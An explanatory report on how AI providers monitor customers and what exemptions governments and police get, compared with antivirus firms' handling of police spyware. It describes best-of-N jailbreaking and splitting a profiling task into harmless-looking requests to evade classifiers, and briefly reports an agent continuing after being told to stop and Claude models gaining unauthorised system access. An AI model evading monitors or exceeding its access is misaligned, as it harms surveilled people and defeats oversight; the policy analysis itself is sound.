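# Government and law-enforcement exemptions from AI providers' safety monitoring

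## What do AI providers monitor, and what can a government be exempted from?

Companies that supply large AI models, such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set rules for how customers may use the models, monitor for violations, and cut off some customers who break the rules. According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, federal, state and local agencies in the United States can buy Claude, and a separate line of models runs in classified environments. An exemption is any relaxation of the ordinary safeguards for a government customer. Police forces, intelligence services, armed forces and civilian agencies may all have reasons to want an exemption, but not all want the same one. A detective may need to do something that the public rules forbid, while an intelligence service may be more concerned about a company's employees reading its prompts (the text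 a user types in).

Police also ask AI companies for other people's conversations as part of investigations. OpenAI (2026) commits to releasing user data to them only under valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Such requests raise a separate issue, the privacy of the people under investigation. This section covers police as users of AI systems.

### What happens to a request

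Everyday work needs no special identity check, but providers look more closely at people who want dual-use capabilities, which can serve both protection and attack, such as finding flaws in software. In Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an individual applicant shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. A government red team (staff who test systems by attacking them) names its lead, gives a rough headcount, confirms that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand, and provides evidence of skill, such as a redacted test report. An organisation can have up to 75 people on "Red Team Access". The next tier up, for testing things like power grids, is limited to 25 people, and Anthropic reviews those applications together with the US government. This is vetted access, in which the provider opens a restricted capability to identified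 users after checks but exempts them from little else. The usage policy still applies in full, Anthropic normally requires that it retain their data, and it can revoke the access.

A provider's usage policy lists what its models may and may not do for people. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars everyone from using Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, charge or arrest, or to track people's movements, communications or associations without their consent. The ban explicitly covers predictive policing and monitoring in police investigations. Police and courts may still use Claude for legal research, and Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) confirmed the company's support for back-office and analytical work. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, require the company's review and approval before its models are used for any law-enforcement, intelligence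 or national-security purpose. The policies don't define "law enforcement purposes", so it is hard to tell whether a police sergeant would need approval to edit a shift roster.

A written rule stops only the people who obey it, so developers also train the model to decline some requests. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, sets out the values and conduct that Anthropic trains for. It is written for the general-access models and notes that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit" it. Trained refusals matter for governments because they are part of the model and so keep working on a network where the provider can see nothing.

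Classifiers are automated systems that score requests or answers for signs of misuse and may block them. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are Claude models, each prompted or further trained to detect a specific type of violation. Several can run at once during a conversation. When one detects a possible violation, the system can add instructions that steer the main model's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. Anthropic does not treat a block by itself as a violation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists blocklists and hash-matching in addition to classifiers. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited material.

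A classifier that checks one request at a time can miss an attack that is visible only across many. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on a prompt and hopes that one gets through. To detect such patterns, providers keep logs. Since June 2026 Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations it had previously promised no retention, with some exceptions. OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default when customers connect their own software to its models. Providers can then use other software to analyse the logs. When Anthropic looks for harmful hacking, it summarises each interaction and then analyses an account's summaries together, which can expose conduct that looks harmful only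 in aggregate.

Human review comes late in the monitoring process. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read retained conversations. An automated flag can give a small group of approved reviewers access, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter. At OpenAI, reviewers weigh the context because an automated system can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent or nuance.

Anthropic can respond by warning a customer, throttling or limiting the account, suspending it, or closing it. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. OpenAI also tries to stop banned users from opening new accounts, and it hears appeals.

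### Four kinds of exemption

A government can negotiate each of these safeguards separately. The table lists each possible concession with the safeguard it affects, and includes vetted access for comparison.

| Arrangement | What it means | Safeguard it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Use exemption | A contract term lets the agency do something the general usage policy forbids | Usage policy |
| Refusal exemption | The provider supplies a model that declines fewer requests than the public version | Trained refusals, sometimes classifiers |
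| Monitoring exemption | The provider does not inspect, record or review the agency's use | Classifiers, logging, human review |
| Suspension exemption | The provider cannot or may not cut off an agency that breaks the terms | Suspension |
| Vetted access | The provider opens a restricted capability to identified users after checks | Identity checks and classifiers; monitoring may continue |

An agency can have any one of the four exemptions without the others. Take the use exemption in Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as it stood in December 2025. Carefully selected agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, while the bans on domestic surveillance, censorship and weapons design stayed in place. That concession changed a rule. It did not by itself switch off a log or a refusal. (The widest use exemption is an "all lawful uses" clause, under which the agency may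 do anything the law permits.)

Conversely, an ordinary customer such as a bank can have a partial monitoring exemption without a use exemption. OpenAI lets eligible customers apply for Zero Data Retention, which keeps their prompts and answers out of the abuse logs, but they must still follow the usage policies. The monitoring exemption is partial because automated systems still check each interaction individually, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

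A provider can also exempt a government from refusals alone, so that the written rules stay the same but the model stops refusing requests. In a statement on its agreement with the US Department of War, OpenAI accused other labs of reducing their guardrails in national-security work and relying mainly on usage policies. OpenAI was describing its competitors, so the claim deserves some caution. An exemption from suspension can stand alone too. A provider could read every log while promising never to switch off the service, and a police force that ran its emergency dispatch on a model might insist on that promise.

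### A police analyst and a protest group

Suppose an analyst in a city police department has a spreadsheet of 40 members of a protest group, a folder of their public posts and some photographs from a march. The analyst asks a model to write a page on each person, covering their employer, friends, political views and likely whereabouts on the day of the next march.

Without an exemption, the department still passes the identity check because the account is its own, but the usage policy forbids the job on several grounds. Anthropic bans compiling dossiers to surveil people, and its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits using an agent (a model that carries out tasks in many steps, using tools) to build profiles based on people's protected attributes. OpenAI would want to approve the department's use beforehand, and it also bans unauthorised profiling. If the analyst asks outright,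 the model will probably decline, and if it doesn't, a classifier may block the answer.

The analyst can also split the task into smaller requests, such as summarising posts, putting names and employers in a table, and finding which people appear together most often. Each request looks like office work, so the provider can detect the larger task only from the logs. Software that examines two weeks of summaries together may flag the account. A reviewer then reads the conversations and sees what the requests add up to, and the provider warns the department or closes the account.

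Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities as its examples of serious misuse. A detector for political profiling may exist, but that can't be assumed. Monitoring does sometimes catch misuse by states. Nimmo (2025), writing for OpenAI, reports that the company has disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that this work has included preventing authoritarian regimes from using its models to control populations.

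In this example, a use exemption would be a contract term that lets the department profile people whom the police suspect of planning violence. (The term is hypothetical, like the analyst. OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships rule out domestic uses that retaliate against people for lawfully exercising their rights.) The model's training would not reflect the contract, so the model might still decline work the department had paid for, and the department might then demand a refusal exemption too. The provider would still have logs and reviewers, but the reviewers would compare what they found with the contract instead of the public policy. If 38 of the 40 members had only ever held placards, a reviewer might notice, ask the department about it, and eventually suspend the account. But the reviewer would have no access to the case file and might misjudge the other two.

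With a monitoring exemption, the contract still covers only people under suspicion and the other 38 profiles still break it, but the provider cannot discover this itself because it has no records to search and no reviewer to search them. It keeps the power to suspend service, but has no grounds to do so until a journalist, a court or a whistleblower supplies the facts. The only remaining safeguard on the analyst's requests is the model's own training, and that is lost too if the department has also negotiated a refusal exemption.

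### Three things monitoring looks for

Arguments about exempting the police tend to focus on authorised users who misuse the tool, such as the analyst. Providers also look for stolen accounts. Some of the misuse Anthropic has seen involved business customers' stolen credentials, and the company says such thefts are hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. Police logins are valuable to thieves, and anyone who steals one also gets all of the account's exemptions.

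The model itself can also misbehave. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues to act after being told to stop. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An analyst's honesty and care offer little protection against an agent that does something nobody asked for.

These purposes can require sending alerts to different people. Both companies are introducing customer-held logs, which keep the records of use in the customer's own systems and run the provider's automated checks there. In Anthropic's version, the flags go straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. That suits a stolen login or a runaway agent, because the department wants to know about it. It may not suit the 40 profiles, because the flag could go to the supervisor who ordered them. In OpenAI's version, the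 company itself receives a narrow signal about the type of activity, without the underlying text, and can use it to decide on enforcement.

### The case on each side

The first argument for exempting governments is legitimacy. A police force in a democracy answers to courts and elected officials. If a legislature has authorised a kind of surveillance and a judge has signed the warrant, a company's reviewer, who has no clearance and no mandate from voters, arguably has no right to read the investigation and decide whether it may continue. OpenAI says it is "not the right institution to oversee government use of AI". Reviewers also make mistakes, and a mistaken suspension during a kidnapping case could lead to a death. Each extra copy of a sensitive log also gives foreign intelligence services another chance to steal it. The rules already frustrate agencies, even before anyone enforces them.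 Gizmodo, citing a report by Semafor, wrote that law-enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's restrictions.

The first argument against exemptions is that a government can do things with 40 profiles that no other customer can, such as raiding homes and making arrests, so an exemption removes the outside observer where misuse would do the most damage. Courts and inspectors have an authority that a company lacks, but they depend heavily on what the agency records and discloses, often long afterwards, and may never see a string of innocuous-looking prompts. The provider's checks can run while the work is going on. Trusting the police is also no reason to trust someone using a stolen police login, or a model that ignores an instruction to stop. The same OpenAI principles include a commitment not to deploy powerful systems "where no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use".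 An exemption can satisfy both of OpenAI's statements only if somebody other than the company has the authority, expertise and access to oversee the use, and the two sides disagree about how often that is true.

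## How did security companies treat spyware installed by the police?

Antivirus companies faced an earlier version of this problem. Their products scan a computer for hostile software, remove it and warn the owner. State agencies secretly install police spyware on people's devices to collect evidence or intelligence. It works much like criminal spyware, so a good scanner will often catch both. From 2001 onwards, journalists and campaigners repeatedly asked the companies whether they would "whitelist" police spyware, meaning set their scanners to ignore it. Most of the companies that answered said no, though some did not rule out complying with a court order.

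### Magic Lantern and the McAfee report

The FBI had begun using key loggers, which record everything a person types, to get around encryption. In one early case, agents obtained a warrant to enter the office of Nicodemo Scarfo, an alleged mobster, and install a key logger on the computer there. *Government Hacking*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, notes that the court's 2001 opinion only summarises how the key logger worked because the rules on classified information protected the rest.

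In November 2001 MSNBC reported that the FBI was building Magic Lantern, a key logger that agents could send by email instead of breaking into a building to install it. The Associated Press then reported that the antivirus company McAfee had contacted the FBI to make sure its product wouldn't detect the tool and tip off a suspect. Within days, one customer, Brett Glass, had removed every product of McAfee's parent company, Network Associates, from a set of workstations and servers and would no longer recommend them to clients, according to a message from him passed on in *McAfee sides with FBI against customers on "Magic Lantern"* (McCullagh, 2001).

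Symantec, a competitor, got into similar trouble. The Register quoted its chief researcher, Eric Chien, as saying that Symantec wouldn't detect such a tool if the FBI controlled it, safeguards prevented misuse and nobody else used it. It would still detect versions that hackers had modified. (The quotation survives in a reader's comment under Schneier's *How Antivirus Companies Handle State-Sponsored Malware* (2013).)

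Symantec and McAfee soon retreated. McCullagh (2001), in *Symantec, McAfee backpedal furiously on espionage enabled-software*, reproduced a Reuters story of December 10 in which both companies said they had no intention of voluntarily changing their products for the FBI. This left open what either would do under a court order. Along with Trend Micro and Sophos, they also denied any contact with the US government on the matter. McCullagh had heard contradictory reports about both companies but was inclined to believe McAfee's on-the-record denial. Public information has not settled whether the Associated Press or McAfee was right.

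### CIPAV and the CNET survey

By 2007 the FBI had a working spyware tool called the "computer and internet protocol address verifier", or CIPAV, and Wired News had obtained an FBI affidavit about it. According to *Can Comodo thwart F.B.I. spyware?*, a forum thread that reproduces the Wired report, CIPAV collected information including the infected computer's internet address, its network card's hardware address and a list of its open ports.

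Graham Cluley of Sophos, a British antivirus company, said the company would add detection for CIPAV if it obtained a copy, and that it might already detect the program. Cluley explained in The Register's *FBI sought approval to use spyware against terror suspects* that Sophos couldn't know whether the police were operating a program or someone else had taken it over. He added that the company couldn't choose between governments if, for example, the Americans asked it to ignore their spyware and the French asked it to detect the same program.

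An antivirus laboratory might not notice that it had received police spyware. An antivirus researcher quoted by SC Media said that laboratories receive tens or hundreds of thousands of samples a day and have no time to trace each one to its source. In practice, a whitelist would therefore require the police to identify their own software.

In July 2007 the news site CNET asked 13 security companies about police spyware (McCullagh 2007, *Will security firms detect police spyware?*). They were IBM, Microsoft, the antivirus makers Symantec, McAfee, Trend Micro, Sophos, Kaspersky and AVG/Grisoft, and Check Point, eEye, Websense, Sana Security and Computer Associates. The first version of the survey asked broadly about whitelisting, and some companies refused to answer. CNET then asked whether it was their policy to alert users to any spyware or key logger, even one that a police or intelligence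 agency had installed "in the absence of a lawful court order signed by a judge". This question was much easier to answer, because a company could promise to expose spyware that no judge had approved and still keep quiet about the rest. CNET also asked whether the companies had ever received a court order to overlook police spyware.

| Subject | What the companies answered |
|---|---|
| General policy | All 13 said they detect police spyware, by Wired's account |
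| Unofficial cooperation with agencies | None acknowledged any |
| Silence under a court order | "Some" indicated they would comply; the article gives no number and names only Symantec |
| Having received such an order | Most said they never had; McAfee and Microsoft declined to answer, and CNET could not reach two others |
| Whitelisting at the request of the police | Check Point said it would, but had never been in that situation |

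Symantec's spokesman at first declined to answer CNET's question, citing court orders and "gray issues". After CNET changed the question, he said that Symantec would definitely alert its customers to police spyware unless a court ordered otherwise, and that no court had. eEye's co-founder, Marc Maiffret, ruled out any exception, saying it wasn't the company's job to do law enforcement's work.

Check Point, which makes the ZoneAlarm security program, gave the most accommodating answer. It said that any outside company with legitimate software could ask for whitelisting, and that it "would afford law enforcement the same courtesy". The full answer, quoted in *Anti-Malware and Police Surveillance* (djtechnocrat, 2009), did not mention a warrant. Drawing on a report by Heise Security, the same blog post says that Trend Micro also refused to comment on dealings with the police, whereas McCullagh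 names only McAfee and Microsoft as refusing.

The survey's questions left another gap. Readers of McCullagh's Slashdot post about the survey, *Will Security Firms Detect Police Spyware?* (cnet-declan, 2007), pointed out that the FBI can also issue national security letters, which need no judge's signature and can forbid the recipient to mention them. A company that had received only such a letter could truthfully say it had never received a court order.

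### Europe's police trojans

European police also wanted to use spyware. *State-Sponsored Spyware* (chrisc, 2007) reports that a German court barred the police in 2007 from using spyware without specific legislation, and that the government drafted a law that would require a judge's approval and limit the surveillance to named targets. British police could already hack into suspects' computers without a warrant. When the Home Office moved to extend remote searches in 2009, Kaspersky and Sophos said they would make no concession in their products (Espiner, 2009, *Security vendors*). Sophos did not object to police hacking itself. In *Sophos versus police spyware in "legal hacking" debate*, Cluley wanted the police to convince a court each time, but promised to detect their software even if the court approved its use.

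In 2011 the companies faced a real case, a German trojan (a hostile program that hides inside or poses as something harmless) known as R2D2. Somebody had installed it on a person's computer as the machine went through customs at Munich airport, and CRN's *Antivirus Firms* recounts that suspicion fell on Germany's federal criminal police. Softpedia reported that F-Secure, a Finnish antivirus company, later gave R2D2 as its example of government spyware it had detected.

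### The Bits of Freedom letter

In 2013 documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), showed that the agency had secretly weakened internet security. Campaigners wondered whether it had also interfered with antivirus software. On October 25 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, wrote to 16 antivirus companies on behalf of 25 organisations and experts. The letter's four questions, which F-Secure published, asked whether the company had ever detected a government's surveillance software, whether a government had ever asked it not to detect such software or not to notify the user, whether it had ever agreed, and how it would respond to such a request in future. The letter also invited companies to say if the law prevented them from answering.

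EDRi's *How antivirus vendors handle state-sponsored malware* (2013) reported that six companies had replied to a letter about state spyware: ESET, F-Secure, Norman Shark, Kaspersky, Panda and Trend Micro. All six had detected state spyware, said that no government had asked them to ignore it, and said they would refuse if one did. Avira's chief executive later said the company would move its headquarters abroad if Germany ordered it to ignore malware. Bitdefender's chief executive, also replying later, said the company had never received the letter and had never whitelisted malware. Avast (2014) replied in January that it hadn't received the letter "officially".

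McAfee, Microsoft and Symantec were among the companies that missed the deadline, and Dark Reading's *Do Antivirus Companies Whitelist NSA Malware?* described the three American companies' silence as odd. But their silence is weak evidence of collusion, because small companies in South Korea, Russia and Britain hadn't answered either. That August, Symantec had also told CRN that it had a strict policy against whitelisting for any government and had never had a request from law enforcement, and McAfee had said that it didn't build back doors into its products.

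Kaspersky said in 2013 that it had received no request to ignore law-enforcement malware. However, Alphr's *Can we trust antivirus companies anymore?*, written after November 2014, reports that the company had been approached through "informal" channels not to detect such malware, and that it would never agree. The approach may have come after the 2013 statement, or Kaspersky may not have counted an informal approach as a request.

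### Regin

In November 2014 the companies came under suspicion again, this time over Regin, an espionage tool that had been infecting networks since at least 2008. The Intercept (2014) linked it to the NSA and GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. Industry sources said they had found it on the systems of the European Union and Belgacom, a Belgian phone company.

Antivirus companies knew about parts of the Regin malware for years before the public heard of it. According to Alphr, F-Secure and Kaspersky were blocking components in 2009, and Symantec was in 2010. Microsoft added an entry to its malware encyclopedia in March 2011 that rated the threat "severe" but did not describe it. The public first heard about Regin when Symantec published a report on November 23, 2014, a day before The Intercept's story.

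Schneier (2014), in *Antivirus Companies Should Be More Open About Their Government Malware Discoveries*, distinguishes protecting customers from warning the public, which critics had conflated. The companies' scanners detected and removed Regin, but the companies withheld a public warning. F-Secure said that customers had asked it not to discuss what it found on their networks. Symantec had not felt "comfortable" publishing until that month, according to Techdirt's *Security Researchers Withheld Regin Malware Details For 'Global Security' Reasons* (2014). Schneier guesses that nobody wanted to publish an incomplete account of such a complicated program, but he thinks that is a poor excuse, since outsiders will rarely have the whole story about a government's tools.

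Fox-IT, the Dutch company that Belgacom hired to clean its network, gave a more troubling reason for keeping quiet about the spyware. Its co-founder, Ronald Prins, said, "We didn't want to interfere with NSA/GCHQ operations." Fox-IT removed the spyware for its client but stayed silent to benefit the agencies it believed had planted it. This is the clearest admitted favour to a government in the episode, and it did not involve whitelisting.

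### Stated policy and actual practice

The companies' stated policies are well documented, and so is some of their practice. They detected R2D2, the commercial surveillance tool FinFisher and parts of Regin. Nobody in these reports and surveys proved that a company had whitelisted police spyware, but a secret whitelist would be hard to prove. Morgan Marquis-Boire, a former Google security professional, told Alphr that antivirus software is so poor at catching targeted malware that a deliberate omission would look like an ordinary miss. Some of Regin's components dated from 2003, so scanners may have missed it for about six years without any company whitelisting it.

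Schneier thought in 2013 that the NSA had probably not asked antivirus companies to whitelist its malware, because it could press American companies but not Russian, Finnish or Czech ones. A reader objected, in what seems a fair point, that American people and companies disproportionately use American antivirus products, so those vendors' cooperation alone would still help with domestic surveillance. Schneier also noted that antivirus companies had ignored malware made by corporations, so they could do the same for a government's.

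Later leaks suggest that the NSA and GCHQ did much of the work of getting past antivirus software themselves. Schneier's *NSA and GCHQ Attacked Antivirus Companies* quotes a report on an NSA slide that lists at least 23 antivirus and security companies as targets, including F-Secure, ESET, Avast and Bitdefender. Symantec, McAfee and Sophos are missing from the slide. Their absence could mean that they were already cooperating, but the two agencies may also have had legal or diplomatic reasons to leave these American and British firms alone.

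### The argument against whitelisting

F-Secure made the fullest case for detecting police spyware. It argued that a warrant names a suspect and applies within a territory, while a scanner runs the same way on every customer's computer worldwide. The scanner can't check that the police program is on the right person's machine or in the right country. It also can't determine who controls the program or where the stolen data goes, so if it let police spyware through, criminals could get their own malware past it by imitating the police version.

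F-Secure concedes that it could make an exception where a valid warrant exists against one of its users, but says it has no way to verify the warrant. It would also have to decide which countries' police could have an exception, and research whether each program was legal in each place. Regin shows how hard it could be to judge legality. GCHQ wouldn't comment on the Belgacom affair but said that its work followed a strict legal framework, while a Belgian federal prosecutor was investigating the same intrusion as a crime. F-Secure argues that a company that ignored a program that turned out to be unlawful would be taking part in the crime, when its duty was to tell the victim.

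The conclusion is about proportion. A warrant exposes one person or group to surveillance, while a whitelist weakens protection for the whole user base.

F-Secure argues that the police shouldn't want scanners to whitelist their spyware either. A scanner can ignore only what it can recognise, so the police would have to put a reliable identifier in it, and anyone who learned the identifier could use it to detect the spyware. The police would also have to reveal the program's existence to many companies, any of which might leak it. A suspect who found the identifier would know that the police were watching, whereas an unmarked infection might be mistaken for ordinary crime. F-Secure advises the police to do what criminals do and keep changing the program until scanners miss it.

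Zwienenberg (2007), in *Magical lights shine on you*, adds that even a worldwide agreement with security companies wouldn't last. After an arrest, an associate could find the trojan in the suspect's backups and publish the details. Someone would then sell a scanner for just that program, and the police would need a new trojan and a new agreement with every company.

### The argument for obeying a warrant

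The police had a real need for spyware, because a wiretap yields nothing readable once a suspect encrypts messages, and chrisc argues that spyware on the device is the only reliable way to get the content. A scanner that exposes the spyware can ruin the investigation, since Zwienenberg acknowledges that the suspect is then likely to delete the evidence. Virus Bulletin's *Magic lanterns shine at terrorists* (2007) reports a poll in which 40% of visitors to the site liked the idea of governments writing viruses to bug terrorists, though security professionals did not.

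A 1994 US law requires telephone companies to make lawful wiretaps possible. If phone companies must help with surveillance that a judge has approved, it is hard to explain in principle why antivirus companies should be free to warn the suspect. In 2007 it was unclear whether American courts could order an antivirus company to cooperate. The Wiretap Act allows courts to direct a "landlord, custodian or other person" to assist, but Kevin Bankston of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told McCullagh that using it this way would be unprecedented and would push the boundaries of the law.

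F-Secure's argument about proportion also depends on there being a single whitelist for everyone. A court could order something narrower, such as a special update that makes one suspect's scanner ignore one program. (McCullagh raised a more alarming possibility, that a court could order the company to deliver the spyware itself through an update, and thought it technically tricky but possible.) The narrower order would leave other customers' scanners intact and give the company a warrant it could check. But it would also give customers a reason to distrust updates, and a scanner soon becomes useless without them. Even so, the case for obeying a specific order is much stronger than the case for Check Point's courtesy, which required only a request.

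### How much of this applies to AI?

Antivirus software protects the person the police are searching, whereas an AI provider that monitors a police account is watching its own customer. The people who may need protection, like the 40 members of the protest group in the earlier example, have no contract with the provider and probably don't know that the account exists.

Maiffret refused to make exceptions for police spyware because eEye's customers were paying for protection. The same loyalty to customers would lead an AI provider to side with the police department, which is the paying customer and wants its case files kept private. To justify monitoring, the provider has to appeal to the harm its customer might do to other people, an argument that antivirus companies seldom had to make.

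F-Secure's point about the whole user base also mostly doesn't apply to AI providers, because a provider can exempt one agency and leave everyone else's safeguards as they were. The provider also knows which agency signed the contract, so it doesn't have to guess a program's origin from its code. A smaller mismatch remains, because a monitoring exemption covers everything a department does with the model, whereas a warrant covers one suspect.

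AI providers have almost the same difficulty as security companies in telling a lawful operator from a thief. A provider knows whose account it is but not who is typing. Unlike Cluley's laboratory, it can watch for abnormal use, but a full monitoring exemption would prevent that.

AI providers also have to decide which governments qualify, but they have more control over this than security companies did. Sophos could not choose whose spyware it received, while an AI company chooses its government customers. The company still needs a reason to exempt one country's police and refuse another's, and a reason that seemed sound when it signed the contract may seem weaker after an election.

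Losing customers' trust is still a risk for AI providers, but it constrains them less than it did security companies. Protesters can't cancel a police department's subscription the way Glass could uninstall McAfee, and other customers will object only if they learn of the exemption. Anyone with a copy of R2D2 could run several scanners on it and compare the results, but outsiders have no similar way to test for a monitoring exemption. They would have to rely on published contract terms, leaks or the provider's word, and the exchanges of 2001 and 2007 show that a carefully worded denial can leave out a lot.

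F-Secure's advice to the police does not apply to AI. Police could rewrite their spyware to get past a scanner, but they can't easily hide their prompts from the company whose servers run the model. The need for secrecy is now also a serious reason for some kind of monitoring exemption, because ordinary monitoring can expose an investigation to outsiders. Antivirus companies never had to address this argument, since whitelisting spyware would itself have forced the police to reveal their tools.

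To hide a trojan reliably, the police needed nearly every antivirus company to cooperate, so a single refusal in Finland or Russia could expose it. But an agency that wants an unmonitored AI model needs only one willing supplier. One AI provider's refusal therefore protects the public much less than F-Secure's did, unless its competitors also refuse or the law requires every provider to monitor its models.

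Regin shows that a company may detect misuse without telling anyone. An AI provider could keep every log, find the 40 profiles and close the account, yet say nothing in public, for reasons similar to those Fox-IT and F-Secure gave. Belgacom could discover the intrusion itself because the spyware was on its own machines, but the protesters have nothing to inspect. The provider may have only the names in the analyst's spreadsheet to contact them with.

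## Which exemptions do AI providers give governments now?

The large AI providers make exceptions for governments, whereas most antivirus companies promised to make none for the police. Several of these AI providers compete for government contracts. Use exemptions are the most common kind and the best documented. Providers reveal much less about whether an agency also gets a more compliant model, freedom from monitoring, or a promise that the provider won't cut off its access.

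The table covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, which makes the Grok models and became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Most of the evidence concerns the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. "Undisclosed" means neither the provider nor the government has published the term, so an exemption may or may not exist.

| Provider | Use exemption | Refusal exemption | Monitoring exemption | Suspension exemption |
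|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, by contract, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate | Yes, for classified material; extent undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed; the general policy lets Anthropic suspend any user |
| OpenAI | Yes, "all lawful purposes" with some stated limits | The department asked for one; OpenAI denies agreeing | OpenAI says it runs its own checks; the government redacted the oversight terms | No, according to OpenAI, which says it can end the contract after a breach |
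| Google | Probably, for "lawful operational use"; contract undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| xAI | Probably, for "lawful operational use"; contract undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Microsoft | Probably, for "lawful operational use"; contract undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed in the US; Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025 |

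### Anthropic's case-by-case clause

Anthropic announced its first use exemptions in 2024, when it made two Claude models available to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud. The exemptions covered foreign-intelligence analysis. Anthropic gave the examples of fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military moves early enough for diplomats to act.

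Anthropic also added a clause on governments to its general policy. It archived two versions of its June 2024 policy, one without the clause and one with it. Both have the same effective date, so the company seems to have edited the policy in place.

The clause is still in the current policy. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract's restrictions and safeguards are adequate to mitigate the potential harms. The clause gives no court, regulator or outside auditor a role in that decision, and it doesn't require the company to publish it. It also isn't limited to intelligence agencies or to the United States, so a police force could in principle get an exemption.

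A help page from December 2025 says Anthropic considers whether the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, how willing the agency is to keep talking to the company, what safeguards exist against misuse and mistakes, and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency faces. Anthropic could use the last criterion to justify treating two governments differently. Sophos had no such basis when it asked how it could choose between the Americans and the French. But the page doesn't set a minimum for any of the five criteria. At that time, the exceptions applied only to models at "AI Safety Level 2", a low grade on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model's capabilities are. The current clause has no such limit, and it is unclear whether Anthropic still applies one.

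The clause covers only use restrictions, but Anthropic has also acknowledged a refusal exemption. When it launched its Claude Gov models for national-security customers in June 2025, it said they refuse less when working with classified information. The exemption could be quite modest, since an intelligence analyst can't do much with a model that refuses to work with classified documents.

Anthropic may have given the US military broader terms than the ones it published. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". Anthropic's general policy bans battlefield management and software for targeting weapons, and the published intelligence exception left the weapons ban in place. If the report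 is right, either an unpublished term allowed this use or the military broke the rules, but outsiders can't tell which.

### Where the "all lawful uses" clause came from

Anthropic's clause allows a use only if it is lawful and the company is satisfied with the safeguards. The US military wanted legality to be the only condition.

In July 2025 the US defense department's digital and AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In a strategy memorandum signed on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services.

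Hegseth's attitude to risk in the memorandum also matters, because a contract that permits any lawful use depends on the government's own rules for its limits. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what people intend. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he named testing and certification among the possible barriers. The board might therefore be able to waive a departmental rule at its next meeting, without the act of Congress needed to change a statute.

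In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed national-security agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. The memorandum extends beyond the armed forces to any agency that serves "a national security role", and its addressees include the FBI director and the secretary of homeland security. It could therefore apply to an FBI counter-terrorism squad, but probably not to a city police department.

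The case for this policy is that a commander can't plan an operation around software that a vendor might switch off halfway through, and that voters didn't elect the vendor. Some critics of military AI share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept it was worrying that private corporations were making wartime decisions that are a state's responsibility. An "all lawful uses" clause addresses that worry, but not Khlaaf's other worry about loosening the models' safeguards.

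The Department of War announced its classified-network agreements on May 1, 2026. The news outlet DW reported seven companies that day, but the department's press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. According to the release, they agreed to supply AI for "lawful operational use" on two classified environments, called Impact Levels 6 and 7. The contracts may contain limits that the release leaves out.

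Anthropic was not on the list, although the military already used Claude on classified networks through Maven, a toolkit from the software company Palantir (Breaking Defense, 2026). Anthropic had refused to sign a follow-up deal without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk", but a federal judge later overturned the designation. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on the day of the announcement that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". With eight suppliers, the department can replace any one that objects to a use, as long as another supplier allows it.

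### What OpenAI's contract allows

OpenAI reached its agreement on February 27 and published part of the wording the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company announced three red lines, each broader than the contract's wording: its technology would not carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

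The contract begins by letting the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. This allows any use that neither the law nor the contract's exceptions forbid. "Operational requirements" are the department's own needs, so they are an odd limit to list.

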